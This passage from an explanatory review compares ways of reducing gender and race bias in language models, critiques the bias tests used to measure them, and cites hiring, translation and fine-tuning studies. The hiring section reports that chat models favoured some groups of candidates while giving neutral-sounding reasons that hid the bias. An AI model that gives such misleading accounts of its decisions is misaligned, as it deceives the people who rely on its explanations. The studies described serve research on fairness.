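| BERT, smaller | 61.24 ± 1.89 | 60.49 ± 1.93 | 0.61 ± 0.29 | 0.51 ± 0.19 |
| BERT, larger | 61.26 ± 1.89 | 55.65 ± 1.97 | 0.52 ± 0.26 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
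| DistilBERT | 59.24 ± 1.95 | 58.85 ± 1.97 | 0.80 ± 0.24 | 0.80 ± 0.24 |
| RoBERTa | 66.80 ± 1.88 | 63.89 ± 1.90 | 0.58 ± 0.17 | 0.48 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 59.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping, which recalculates a score many times on random resamples of the test items. GPT-2's figures come from a separate table without margins.

For the smaller BERT, whose best edit used only the decoder's constant term, both changes are well within the margins of error. DistilBERT barely changed, which fits its negligible gain in BalancedBS. The larger BERT's StereoSet score fell by 5.6 points, about halfway to balance, but its SEAT score didn't improve.

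RoBERTa is a borderline case. Drechsel and Herbold call an improvement significant only if the two intervals don't overlap, and RoBERTa's do. This rule is stricter than the usual one. If the two scores were independent, the margin of error for their difference would be:

√(1.88² + 1.90²) ≈ 2.67

RoBERTa's score fell by 2.91, slightly more than the usual test requires. Both versions of the model answered the same items, so comparing them item by item would probably give a narrower margin. GPT-2's fall of 3.54 would also pass the usual test if its margins are similar. The strict rule is still sensible because, with so many methods and models in the comparison, chance alone would produce some differences that pass the usual test.

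The individual scores also show why GRADIEND works well with INLP. On the smaller BERT, INLP accounts for nearly all of the combination's improvement, scoring 55.00 on StereoSet alone and 55.07 with GRADIEND. On the larger BERT, GRADIEND accounts for most of it, scoring 55.65 alone and 55.52 with INLP. Only RoBERTa clearly benefits from both. GRADIEND lowers its score by 2.91 points, INLP by 4.09 and the combination by 6.29.

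The main strength of combining GRADIEND with INLP is therefore reliability. The combination was the only method in the preprint that significantly improved StereoSet scores for all four BERT-type models. INLP alone did so for all but the larger BERT. Someone who needs the most dependable result on these tests has good reason to use both, but the rank of 0.88 is weak evidence of how well GRADIEND works by itself.

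In Drechsel and Herbold's preprint, SentDebias and SelfDebias didn't significantly improve StereoSet scores for any of the four BERT-type models, and no method significantly improved SEAT scores. They conclude that the benefits of existing methods are less clear than earlier research suggested. The same caution applies to GRADIEND, which on its own met their standard for improvement in only one of those four models.

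### Models biased on purpose also score well

Drechsel and Herbold also ran the same tests on the versions they had deliberately biased. On StereoSet, the versions biased towards women had an average rank of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the balanced ones. The table shows the scores for three models.

| Model and test | Unedited | Balanced | Biased towards women | Biased towards men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
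| BERT, smaller, StereoSet | 61.24 | 60.49 | 58.95 | 59.86 |
| BERT, larger, StereoSet | 61.26 | 55.65 | 60.15 | 59.67 |
| RoBERTa, StereoSet | 66.80 | 63.89 | 62.64 | 66.16 |
| BERT, smaller, SEAT | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| BERT, larger, SEAT | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa, SEAT | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

All six deliberately biased versions in the table did better on StereoSet than the unedited models. The version biased towards women also beat the balanced one for the smaller BERT and RoBERTa and for DistilBERT (56.05 against 58.85). On SEAT, the versions biased towards women did badly, but those biased towards men had the best scores for all three models. Yet the version of the smaller BERT biased towards men, which scored as the least biased on SEAT, predicted almost only male names in the earlier name test.

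In the preprint, Drechsel and Herbold call the StereoSet result intuitively reasonable. They argue that most of the original models favoured men, and that the edits towards women weren't strong enough to reverse this completely. This explanation doesn't fit their other results. The edit to the smaller BERT did reverse its bias, making it predict almost only female names. RoBERTa already favoured female names before editing, yet its version biased towards women is the one that improved significantly on StereoSet.

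A better explanation is that StereoSet and the name test measure different things. The name test states a trait and checks which gender the model expects, while the StereoSet item about girls states the gender and checks which trait the model expects. If a model's probabilities were fully consistent, the two would be related as follows:

P(girl | soft) / P(boy | soft) = [P(soft | girl) / P(soft | boy)] × [P(girl) / P(boy)]

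An edit that makes a model more likely to predict women in every context changes the last factor. Such an edit could leave the StereoSet score unchanged, because that score depends on how likely "soft" is once the sentence has mentioned girls. A model could therefore score well on StereoSet even if it nearly always predicts women, or nearly always predicts men.

This explains why the deliberate bias does no harm on StereoSet, but not why the scores improve. One possibility is that any sizeable change to the weights degrades what the model has learned and moves its choices closer to 50%. A control could test this by adding random changes of the same size to the same weights. If these lowered the StereoSet score as much as GRADIEND's changes did, the improvement couldn't be attributed to the learned direction. Drechsel and Herbold didn't report such a control.

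### Criticism of the bias tests

Other researchers had found problems with these tests before GRADIEND existed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two other collections. Many items had flaws, such as sentences that express no meaningful stereotype, grammatical errors, and pairs that differ in more than the social group. Such items can change a model's score for reasons unrelated to bias. Even a well-made StereoSet item has this weakness to some extent. If "soft" is a more common word than "determined", a model may prefer it whether the sentence is about girls or boys.

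*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* found that improvements on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs often came with a loss of language ability, which makes it hard to tell whether a method reduced bias or just made the model worse. GRADIEND mostly preserved language scores, so this problem applies less to it than to dropout.

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SEAT, reported mixed results and suspicious patterns of sensitivity, and warned that the test's assumptions may not hold in general. Individual tests within SEAT can also be noisy. On the test that pairs mathematics and the arts with gendered words, the unedited version of the smaller BERT had an effect size of 0.57 ± 0.62, so the test can't establish even the direction of the association.

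Because the score averages the sizes of the six effects without their signs, random errors in either direction count as bias, and a model with no true association would still score above 0. With a margin of 0.5 on each effect, its expected score would be about 0.2. The average also hides reversals. INLP improved the smaller BERT's score from 0.61 to 0.37, but the effect for mathematics went from 0.57 to −0.65, an association of about the same size in the opposite direction.

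CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that are identical except for the group they mention, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. Its score is the percentage of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. The preprint includes this test, but the ICLR version leaves it out of the comparison. The margins of error on the test were about six points. The smaller BERT scored 54.42 ± 6.05 before debiasing. That interval already included the ideal score of 50, so no method could have produced a significant improvement.

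Drechsel and Herbold attribute the wide margins of error to a sample of only 1,508 pairs. But that is the whole collection, covering nine kinds of bias, and would give a margin of about 2.5 points. A margin of six points corresponds to about 260 pairs, roughly the number that concern gender.

Van der Wal proposes judging bias tests by the standards psychologists apply to their own tests. One is convergent validity, which means that two measures of the same thing should agree. The tests in this comparison often disagree. On the smaller BERT, INLP improved the StereoSet score by more than six points but worsened the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.4, although the second change is within the margin of error. The versions biased towards women rank in the middle on StereoSet and do badly on SEAT. When the ranks from two such tests are averaged, a method can place above the others without having reduced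 any single kind of bias by much.

### Race and religion

For race and religion, no method improved SEAT scores significantly. Drechsel and Herbold attribute GRADIEND's weaker results to the noisier training data and to using a single axis for each edit. They worked with three racial groups and three religions but trained each GRADIEND on only two groups, so an edit that balances Black and White people may not reduce stereotypes of Asian people.

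The encoders' behaviour supports this explanation. The features for Black and White often separated White from everyone else, and the religion features suggested that the models represent Judaism and Islam as closer to each other than to Christianity. Three groups that differ this unevenly don't fit well on one line.

The choice of edit is another likely cause. BalancedBS has the same weakness here as for GPT-2's names, because the models hardly ever predicted the relevant words. For the feature contrasting Asian and Black, the smaller BERT gave words for the Asian group a probability of about 0.00000009 and words for the Black group about 0.0008, a ratio of more than 9,000 to one. The published table also lists identical probabilities before and after editing for every selected model, so readers can't use it to check whether the balance improved.

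### Independent replication

No outside group appears to have reproduced the GRADIEND results. The published comparisons all come from Drechsel and Herbold, and the later papers on German articles and the Python package come from the same group.

Much of the work would be easy to check because Drechsel and Herbold have published the gender-debiased versions of all seven models and their modified test software. Another group could download the models and repeat StereoSet and SEAT without training a GRADIEND. That would confirm the scores but not the method, because the models came from selected training runs and a search over 240 edits. A fuller replication would train new GRADIENDs from several random seeds, select the edits in the same way and include random weight changes as a control. The larger BERT would be the best model to start with because it improved most on StereoSet.

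## Removing stereotypes without removing true gender information

A debiased model should stop assuming that a nurse is a woman, but it should still continue "Alice said that" with "she". None of the tests in the comparison above checks the second requirement directly. A gender feature is active in both cases, so a method that finds one hasn't necessarily found the right feature to remove.

Researchers working on simple word vectors noticed early that debiasing could remove true gender information. According to *GKnow* (2026), a paper on how far gender bias and factual gender are entangled, Zhao and colleagues excluded words that are gendered by definition from debiasing in 2018. A list of excluded words is less useful for a transformer, which computes a new vector for each word in each sentence and can mix stereotypes and factual gender in that vector. *GKnow* also cites a 2023 study in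 which Zakizadeh and colleagues built a test from gendered text and found that debiasing can damage factual gender information.

Limisiewicz and colleagues put the goal into one equation. They give a model prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" and "The king laughed because", and calculate y, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". Human annotators had rated each noun twice on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for its stereotype (x_s) and once for its factual gender (x_f). A linear fit then gives:

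y = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

The slope a_s measures how strongly stereotypes affect the pronoun, a_f does the same for factual gender, and b is a general preference for "he". An ideal edit would bring a_s to 0 and leave a_f unchanged.

### What GRADIEND's edits do to "waiter" and "waitress"

GRADIEND learns from sentences about factual gender (GENTER), but stereotyped sentences determine which edit is chosen, so nothing in the procedure rewards a high a_f. An edit that halves both slopes could score as high on BalancedBS as one that halves only a_s. Drechsel and Herbold describe the debiasing direction as "effectively removing the established factual associations".

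Their published sample predictions allow a rough check. A debiased model may reasonably put "nurse" after "The man worked as a", since a man can be a nurse, but "waitress" is wrong there because the word means a woman. The table shows the results for "waiter" and "waitress" after that prompt. A dash means the word was not among the model's ten most likely predictions. For GPT-2 and the LLaMA models, each published percentage is the word's share of the total for those ten predictions.

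| Model | "Waiter" before | "Waitress" before | "Waiter" after | "Waitress" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 3.7% | – | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| BERT, larger | 3.8% | – | – | 1.0% |
| DistilBERT | 3.3% | – | 3.4% | – |
| RoBERTa | 3.8% | – | 2.3% | – |
| GPT-2 | 11.4% | – | – | 28.7% |
| LLaMA | 10.5% | – | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| LLaMA, instruction-tuned | 9.5% | – | 15.8% | – |

In four of the seven models, "waitress" entered the top ten predictions for a man. The larger BERT is the most troubling case because its StereoSet score improved more than any other BERT-type model's. After "Bob worked as a", its edited version gives "waitress" a probability of 2.0%, while "waiter" has dropped out of the top ten, so its probability is no higher than the tenth word's 1.3%.

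The edited GPT-2 gives nearly the same list of jobs for both genders. "Waitress" has a share of 28.7% after "The man" and 28.8% after "The woman", and "prostitute", "nurse" and "maid" follow in both lists. A test that only compared the two lists would find hardly any bias, although the model now predicts stereotypically female jobs for both. These few prompts can't establish how common such errors are, but they show that the edits can damage factual gender information.

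### "Is [NAME] a woman or a man?"

Drechsel and Herbold also ask the models "Is [NAME] a woman or a man?" and average the probabilities of the two answers over all names. This extends the evaluation to words that GRADIEND was not trained on. However, the average hides the results for individual names, as an example with two names and three imaginary models shows.

| Model | "Woman" for Alice | "Woman" for Bob | Average for "woman" | Average for "man" |
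|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both names | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No information about either name | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong about both names | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three look perfectly unbiased. On a list with equal numbers of women's and men's names, the average can show a general tendency to answer "man", but it can't distinguish knowledge from ignorance or even from systematic error. The question is also about factual gender, so an answer for Alice that moves from 0.98 towards 0.50 loses true information.

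Subtracting the averages of the two groups of names would separate the models:

factual gap = average P(woman) for women's names − average P(woman) for men's names

The three models score 0.96, 0 and −0.96. The equivalent gap between stereotypically female and stereotypically male sentences, described earlier, measures stereotyping. A successful edit would shrink the stereotype gap and keep the factual gap close to its original value.

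GENTER could provide a larger test. BERT helped to filter its templates, so unedited BERT models should score close to 100% on the held-out ones. A substantial drop after an edit would directly measure the loss of factual gender information.

### Protecting factual gender during the edit

2DAMA, a method by Limisiewicz and colleagues, is designed to remove stereotypes while protecting factual gender information. It adds this protection to their weight-edit version of LEACE. The stereotype signal comes from 219 professions in 11 sentence templates, and the factual signal comes from 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" in the same templates.

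2DAMA finds the directions in a layer's output that vary with stereotypes or factual gender. It keeps a direction if its covariance with stereotypes is less than t times its covariance with factual gender, and erases the rest. The threshold t is usually 0.05, so the method keeps only directions that relate almost entirely to factual gender.

Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing stereotypes leaves the covariance with factual gender intact if the two signals lie in directions at right angles and are independent given the activations. They think a real model is unlikely to meet these conditions, and their measurements support this view. In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 2DAMA erased 712 directions and kept 12. This removed 99.6% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender.

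The effect on pronouns is smaller. The table gives each model's a_s and a_f before editing, after erasing stereotypes with no protection, and after 2DAMA.

| Model | Unedited | No protection | 2DAMA | a_f expected from a milder unprotected edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.234, 0.311 | 0.118, 0.171 | 0.128, 0.187 | 0.183 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.244, 0.322 | 0.098, 0.159 | 0.119, 0.206 | 0.182 |
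| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.262, 0.333 | 0.084, 0.157 | 0.140, 0.209 | 0.212 |

2DAMA preserves more factual gender than the unprotected edit in every model, but it also leaves more stereotyping. A milder unprotected edit would be a simpler way to get that result. The last column estimates the effect of such an edit, assuming that milder edits lie on a straight line between the unprotected result and the unedited model. At the same a_s, 2DAMA keeps clearly more factual gender than this estimate only in the 13-billion-parameter model (0.206 against 0.182), and the difference is negligible in the other two. The straight line is only an approximation, and a proper test would run unprotected edits at several strengths.

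The case for protection is stronger in translation. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, and measured how accurately it chose the grammatical gender of professions. In Czech, the unedited model was 2.1 points more accurate for men than for women. Erasing stereotypes without protection widened this gap to 17.7 points. 2DAMA limited it to 14.6 points with t = 0.05 and 7.2 with t = 1, the setting that protects more directions. With t = 1, the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped cases still fell from 26.3 to 22.4 points. Results were less predictable in German, where the same setting turned a 3.7-point gap in favour of men into a 10.1-point gap in favour of women.

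The protected examples are nouns with a fixed gender, such as "chairwoman". Protecting these nouns may not preserve the link between "Alice" and "she", because a model could represent the gender of names in other directions.

### Removing latents and checking the names

Shan and Mueller tested Gemma-2-9B on both name recognition and stereotypes about professions. They gave the model lists of eight words and told it to write "Male" or "Female" after each. The gender associated with a name is a proper basis for the answer, but for professions such as "nurse" and "engineer", the model can only rely on stereotypes. They used similar prompts to have the model choose one of four racial groups or, for professions, one of five levels of education. The tests covered 400 names and 41 professions.

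They ranked sparse autoencoder latents in each layer by two criteria, attribution and correlation, and set the top 100 to zero. Attribution estimates how much a latent raises the probability of the model's answer. Correlation measures how closely its activation follows the demographic label. They also tried ablating only the latents on both lists, and only those on the attribution list but not on the correlation list.

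The bias score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers, P, and a reference distribution, R:

KL = Σ P(c) · log(P(c) / R(c))

For gender and race, the reference gives every group an equal share, so 0 means balanced. For education, the reference comes from US labour statistics. The gender and race columns below show the results of ablating latents found in the name tasks, and the last column shows the results of ablating latents found in the education task.

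| Latents ablated | Gender of names correct | Gender bias | Race of names correct | Race bias | Education bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 0.686 | 94.9% | 0.910 | 1.692 |
| Attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 | 92.9% | 0.599 | 2.969 |
| Correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 | 95.2% | 1.125 | 1.172 |
| On both lists | 87.5% | 0.688 | 95.1% | 1.784 | 1.600 |
| Attribution only | 88.1% | 0.638 | 93.1% | 0.615 | 2.872 |

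Attribution reduced gender bias by 6.1% and race bias by 34.2%, with little effect on the recognition of names. But it increased education bias by 75.5%, because the model began to output "Bachelor" for nearly every profession. Correlation reduced education bias by 30.7% but increased race bias.

The gender result is much weaker than it looks. Nearly all professions kept exactly the same score, and the improvements that Shan and Mueller list are −0.59 for "cook" and −0.54 each for "CEO" and "supervisor". Each profession came up eight times. The published scores imply base-2 logarithms, so a profession that gets the same gender all eight times scores 1, and changing one answer lowers the score by 0.54, to 0.46. The drop for "cook" matches one changed answer out of seven valid ones. Averaged over 41 professions, these three drops come to 0.041, nearly all of the improvement from 0.686 to 0.644.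 The 6.1% improvement therefore seems to rest on three changed answers out of about 328.

A second test, Winogender, gives better evidence. It contains 720 sentences in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of them the pronoun contradicts the stereotype of the job. Ablating attribution latents from the gender and profession task raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, or by 24 sentences. Accuracy on the other 480, calculated from the overall figures, fell from about 83.0% to 82.3%. The model relied less on stereotypes and still followed pronouns about as well as before. All four ways of choosing latents gave similar results on this test, so the choice may matter less than the first test suggests.

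It is less clear that the ablated latents represent bias. Shan and Mueller describe latents that respond to dates, technical terms and programming syntax, and suggest that the model associates formal language with certain groups. A simpler explanation is that these latents respond to the prompt, which asks for a rigid list of words, hyphens and labels. Two other findings fit this explanation. Ablating attribution latents from the gender and profession task increased the perplexity of the model's lists by 70.5%, a sign of messier output. When the label had to come before the word, ablating attribution latents still reduced gender bias but made the model worse at recognising names, and every race ablation increased race bias. A latent that represented a stereotype should depend less on that order.

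### Making the model more aware of the attribute

All these methods are based on the assumption that a model becomes fairer when an attribute has less influence on it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where giving the attribute more influence made the model fairer. They studied race in Llama 3 by comparing base models with aligned versions, which had been trained further to make them helpful and harmless chatbots.

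They measured explicit bias by asking the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". They measured implicit bias by asking it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". A balanced model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. In the largest model they tested, alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%.

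Sun and colleagues then looked at how a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version represented the two words. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, whereas those from the base model favoured neither strongly. They hypothesise that the aligned model avoids racist answers only when it represents a prompt as being about race.

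To test this, they strengthened the racial meaning of the two words. Replacing the words' activations with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered it to 42.4%, slightly overshooting the balanced score of 50%. The paper's headline figure of 54.9% is the drop from 97.3% to 42.4% in percentage points.

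The fine-tuning examples may have taught the model more than awareness. One of their answers describes how employers treat Black and white staff differently, and a model that learns to discuss racial inequality might also avoid stereotyped pairings. Replacing activations doesn't raise this problem, so the 26-point fall it produced is less ambiguous evidence for the hypothesis. Fine-tuning only the later layers also raised the share of questions the model failed to answer clearly in a separate bias test from 0.7% to 17.4%. Fine-tuning only the earlier layers limited this to 3.7% and reduced implicit bias more.

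Sun and colleagues leave to future work whether the finding extends to gender. A model can read "black" and "white" as colours, but "woman" and "man" have no comparable second meaning. The proposed mechanism also requires safety training, which BERT and GPT-2 never had. In Claude 3 Sonnet, which did have it, strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias made stereotyped answers more common. Still, the finding suggests a risk in erasing gender information from chat models. If a model has learned to avoid sexist answers when it detects that gender is involved, removing its gender feature could also stop it from avoiding them.

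### Beyond two genders

Factual gender isn't always female or male. If a text establishes that Alex goes by "they", both "she" and "he" are errors. GRADIEND can't represent this, because the midpoint between male and female, where a non-binary person would fall, is already the target for words unrelated to gender. The equation for y also omits "they". Limisiewicz and colleagues list it as a possible continuation, but y compares only "he" and "she", so a model that never used "they" could still get a perfect score.

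You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, looked for three separate sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their larger dataset has 8,600 sentences each with feminine, masculine and neutral wording, such as "actress" with "she" or a neutral job title with "they". They recorded the hidden neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, which avoids the problem with D'Souza's experiments. For each neuron, they compared one category with the other two on three measures:

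- the difference in average activation, in standard deviations
- the difference in the log-odds that the neuron is active
- the difference in average activation, relative to its average for the other two categories

Each set included only neurons that clearly favoured one category on the combined score. In the larger dataset, most of the selected neurons were in the first three layers. Because they are so early in the model, many of them may simply detect words such as "she" and "actress", much like the embedding latents in the SHIFT experiment.

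To test the sets, You and colleagues asked the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form, with the neurons for the other two categories switched off. They then counted gendered words as a share of all words. When the target was feminine, the share of feminine words in Qwen's output rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra feminine word in every 30 sentences of 20 words. The largest increase was 0.89 points, for feminine wording in Llama. Two earlier methods often caused larger changes, but in the wrong direction or category.

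Neutral wording was the hardest to control. The share of neutral words rose by 0.22 points in one of the four model-dataset combinations and was unchanged or lower in the other three. You et al. acknowledge that their neutral set may include neurons with other functions. This seems likely, since words such as "they" and "person" also appear in many sentences where nobody's gender is at issue.

Human ratings were more favourable. Two annotators judged that 99.0% and 94.4% of the rewritten sentences had the intended gender, up from 85.4% and 86.9% without the intervention. They disagreed about whether the intervention preserved the sentences' meaning. One annotator's score for this rose from 98.0% to 100%, and the other's fell from 93.4% to 85.9%.

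These experiments measure control over wording and provide little evidence about stereotypes, because every prompt specified a gender. A test of bias would use the same neurons on prompts that don't specify gender. With the feminine and masculine sets switched off, the model should continue "The nurse said that" with "they" more often. It would also have to continue "Alice said that" with "she", and a story about Alex with "they".

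## Checking whether the effect lasts after fine-tuning and in realistic use

The bias tests described so far measured bias immediately after an edit or during an intervention. But people often train a model like BERT further on their own task. This step, called fine-tuning, changes the weights again and could undo an edit. Real tasks may also be very different from the sentences in a bias test.

### Fine-tuning on another task

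Drechsel and Herbold used the Winograd Schema Challenge, the SuperGLUE task about what a pronoun refers to, to examine the effect of fine-tuning. They applied GRADIEND to all their models except the two LLaMAs, either before fine-tuning, after it, or both. The table shows the StereoSet scores, where 50 is balanced.

| Model | Unedited | GRADIEND only | Fine-tuning only | GRADIEND, then fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then GRADIEND | GRADIEND before and after |
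|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 61.23 | 60.48 | 48.57 | 49.00 | 46.16 | 46.90 |
| BERT, larger | 61.23 | 55.64 | 46.60 | 50.79 | 51.28 | 49.34 |
| DistilBERT | 59.25 | 58.85 | 50.53 | 46.80 | 47.60 | 47.65 |
| RoBERTa | 66.82 | 63.92 | 50.33 | 46.43 | 48.05 | 50.13 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 | 59.11 | 62.50 | 57.93 | 59.33 | 58.51 |

The paper seems to have swapped DistilBERT's StereoSet and SEAT scores, and the row above corrects this. The paper lists a StereoSet score of 84.32 for the unedited model, but its main results give 59.24. The changes printed beside the scores confirm the swap. For SEAT they are simple differences, but for StereoSet they show how much closer the score came to 50. Fine-tuning moved one of DistilBERT's scores from 59.25 to 50.53, and the printed change is 8.72. That equals 9.25 − 0.53, so this must be the StereoSet score.

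Drechsel and Herbold write that fine-tuning alone generally reduced bias, except in DistilBERT and GPT-2. With the swapped columns corrected, DistilBERT's StereoSet score improved about as much as the two BERT models' scores, and GPT-2 is the only exception on that test.

Fine-tuning alone brought the smaller BERT much closer to balance than GRADIEND did. Fine-tuning on a pronoun task is unlikely to have removed stereotypes, especially since most of the fine-tuned versions had apparently learned only to give the same answer every time. Applying GRADIEND after fine-tuning lowered the smaller BERT's accuracy from 62.50% to 36.54%, probably because the edit switched nearly all its answers from one option to the other.

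A more likely explanation for the StereoSet scores is that fine-tuning damaged the models' ability to predict words. The task trains a model to choose between two answers, so nothing in it preserves that ability. A model that ranks words at random scores 50 on StereoSet. The StereoSet language score would show this damage, but the results include only the two bias scores and the task accuracy.

The first four models' scores ended up near 50 with or without GRADIEND, so they can't show whether its effect lasts. GPT-2 is more informative, since fine-tuning alone hardly changed its StereoSet score. It scored 57.93 after GRADIEND and fine-tuning, compared with 62.50 after fine-tuning alone, so the improvement lasted. Drechsel and Herbold nevertheless write that GPT-2 lost the debiasing effect. Its SEAT scores fit that description better, rising from 0.15 after GRADIEND to 0.37 after the subsequent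 fine-tuning, compared with 0.17 after fine-tuning alone. The StereoSet and SEAT results therefore conflict for the only model that could have shown whether the effect lasts.

A better experiment would use a task the models can learn, repeat the training with several random seeds, and report language scores. It would compare the fine-tuned models with and without the edit. Drechsel and Herbold already fine-tuned their edited models on the GLUE tasks to measure language ability, so running StereoSet on those fine-tuned models would take little extra work.

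The practical advice on when to edit the model doesn't depend on the results. Editing after fine-tuning prevents the training from overwriting the edit, but the edit may harm the skill the model has just learned. Editing first lets one debiased model serve many tasks, but each user then has to check whether bias is still reduced after fine-tuning.

### Gender information that survives debiasing

A model can also pass a bias test while keeping much of the bias in another form. Gonen and Goldberg showed this in 2019 with word vectors from which earlier methods had largely removed the gender direction. Words like "nurse" and "receptionist" no longer leaned towards "she" by the usual measure, but words that had leaned the same way were still close to one another. Grouping the words by similarity largely restored the split between female-leaning and male-leaning words, and a classifier trained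 on some of them could predict the former lean of most others.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. The first coordinate is the gender direction, and the second reflects how much a job involves caring for people.

| Word | Original vector | After removing the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.8, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| Nanny | (0.7, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Mechanic | (−0.8, −0.7) | (0, −0.7) |
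| Engineer | (−0.6, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

The first coordinate is now 0 for every word, but the sign of the second still shows which jobs used to lean female. A program trained on these vectors could learn to treat the two groups differently again. Removing the second coordinate too would destroy real information about the jobs, so recovering gender from the vectors is a warning sign but doesn't prove that debiasing failed.

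Classifiers can easily recover gender from language models that have not been debiased. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict gender from the vectors that eleven families of models produced for the Bias in Bios biographies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a linear classifier scored 0.97 for DeBERTa and 1.00 for the other ten, and a classifier with a hidden layer did no better. The gender labels are based on pronouns in the biographies, so the classifiers may have needed little more than traces of "he" and "she". These scores provide a baseline for testing a debiased model.

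The SHIFT experiment came close to such a test, because Marks and colleagues retrained their classifier on the biased biographies after removing the gender latents. The classifier could have learned to use any strong remaining gender signal, yet its predictions matched gender only 52.0% of the time. This is encouraging, but the classifier could also succeed by using profession alone, so training would have done little to make it use weaker traces of gender. A stricter test would train a new classifier to predict gender itself.

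The same test needs more care with GRADIEND, because an edited model should still represent Alice as a woman. A suitable version would use sentence openings like "The nurse said that", which don't state the person's gender. A classifier would then try to predict the original model's preference for "she" or "he" from the edited model's activations. The test should use professions that are absent from the classifier's training data, since the classifier could otherwise memorise that the original model preferred "she" for nurses.

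Even when a classifier finds gender information, the model may not use it. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions whose text settles the answer, adding either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. Classifiers trained to tell these two versions apart worked best on activations from the middle layers (layer 15 in Llama). However, the estimated influence on the model's answer peaked in the final layer, a gap of 36% to 53% of the model's depth.

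Some of this gap is unavoidable because a model computes its answer directly from the final layer's output. But the gap means that the layer where a classifier detects a stereotype most easily may be a poor place to remove it.

### From bias tests to hiring decisions

A model can score low on a bias test and still behave unfairly on a task. In the 2020 study of dropout and CDA, both methods reduced gendered correlations on some tests but not on one that used biographies. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the bias in word vectors with the bias of systems built on them and found no reliable correlation.

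A similar gap appears in newer chat models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs from information technology, with the names changed to suggest a different gender or race, and asked them which candidates to interview. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

The prompts also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, these instructions were enough to keep bias minimal. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates now reached 12%, although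 the instructions were the same. (This maximum covers both gender and race.)

The bias consistently favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. The models' explanations gave neutral-sounding reasons, so reading them didn't reveal the bias. An engineer who tests instructions only on simple prompts may therefore overestimate how well they work.

Karvonen and Marks also changed the activations of the open models. At each layer, they computed the average activations for two groups, r₊ and r₋. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, u. The neutral point is halfway between the groups:

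b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

While the model runs, the method moves every activation vector to that point along u, much like the corrected projection of Cyberey and colleagues. If the average share along u is 3 for women and 1 for men, every vector gets a share of 2. Setting the shares to 0 instead left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

The directions came from short synthetic scenarios, but they also worked on the real CVs. Bias typically fell below 1% and was always below 2.5%. The method also reduced racial bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

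This is the best evidence so far that changing a model's internals can reduce bias in a realistic task. In Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tests, by contrast, ablating a handful of race latents barely helped. One possible reason for the contrast is that an average difference between groups captures information that an autoencoder spreads over many latents.

Hiring is also a favourable case because a candidate's gender should not affect the decision, so hiding it from the model does no harm. A model that writes stories needs to know its characters' genders. The result also doesn't carry over directly to GRADIEND, because Drechsel and Herbold chose their edits to balance the names a model predicts. An edit that makes women's names more likely could leave a preference for female candidates unchanged or even strengthen it.

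### Harsher judgements of men

Most of the tests above measure traditional stereotypes, such as the link between women and nursing. Several 2026 studies instead test whether newer models judge men and women by the same standard.

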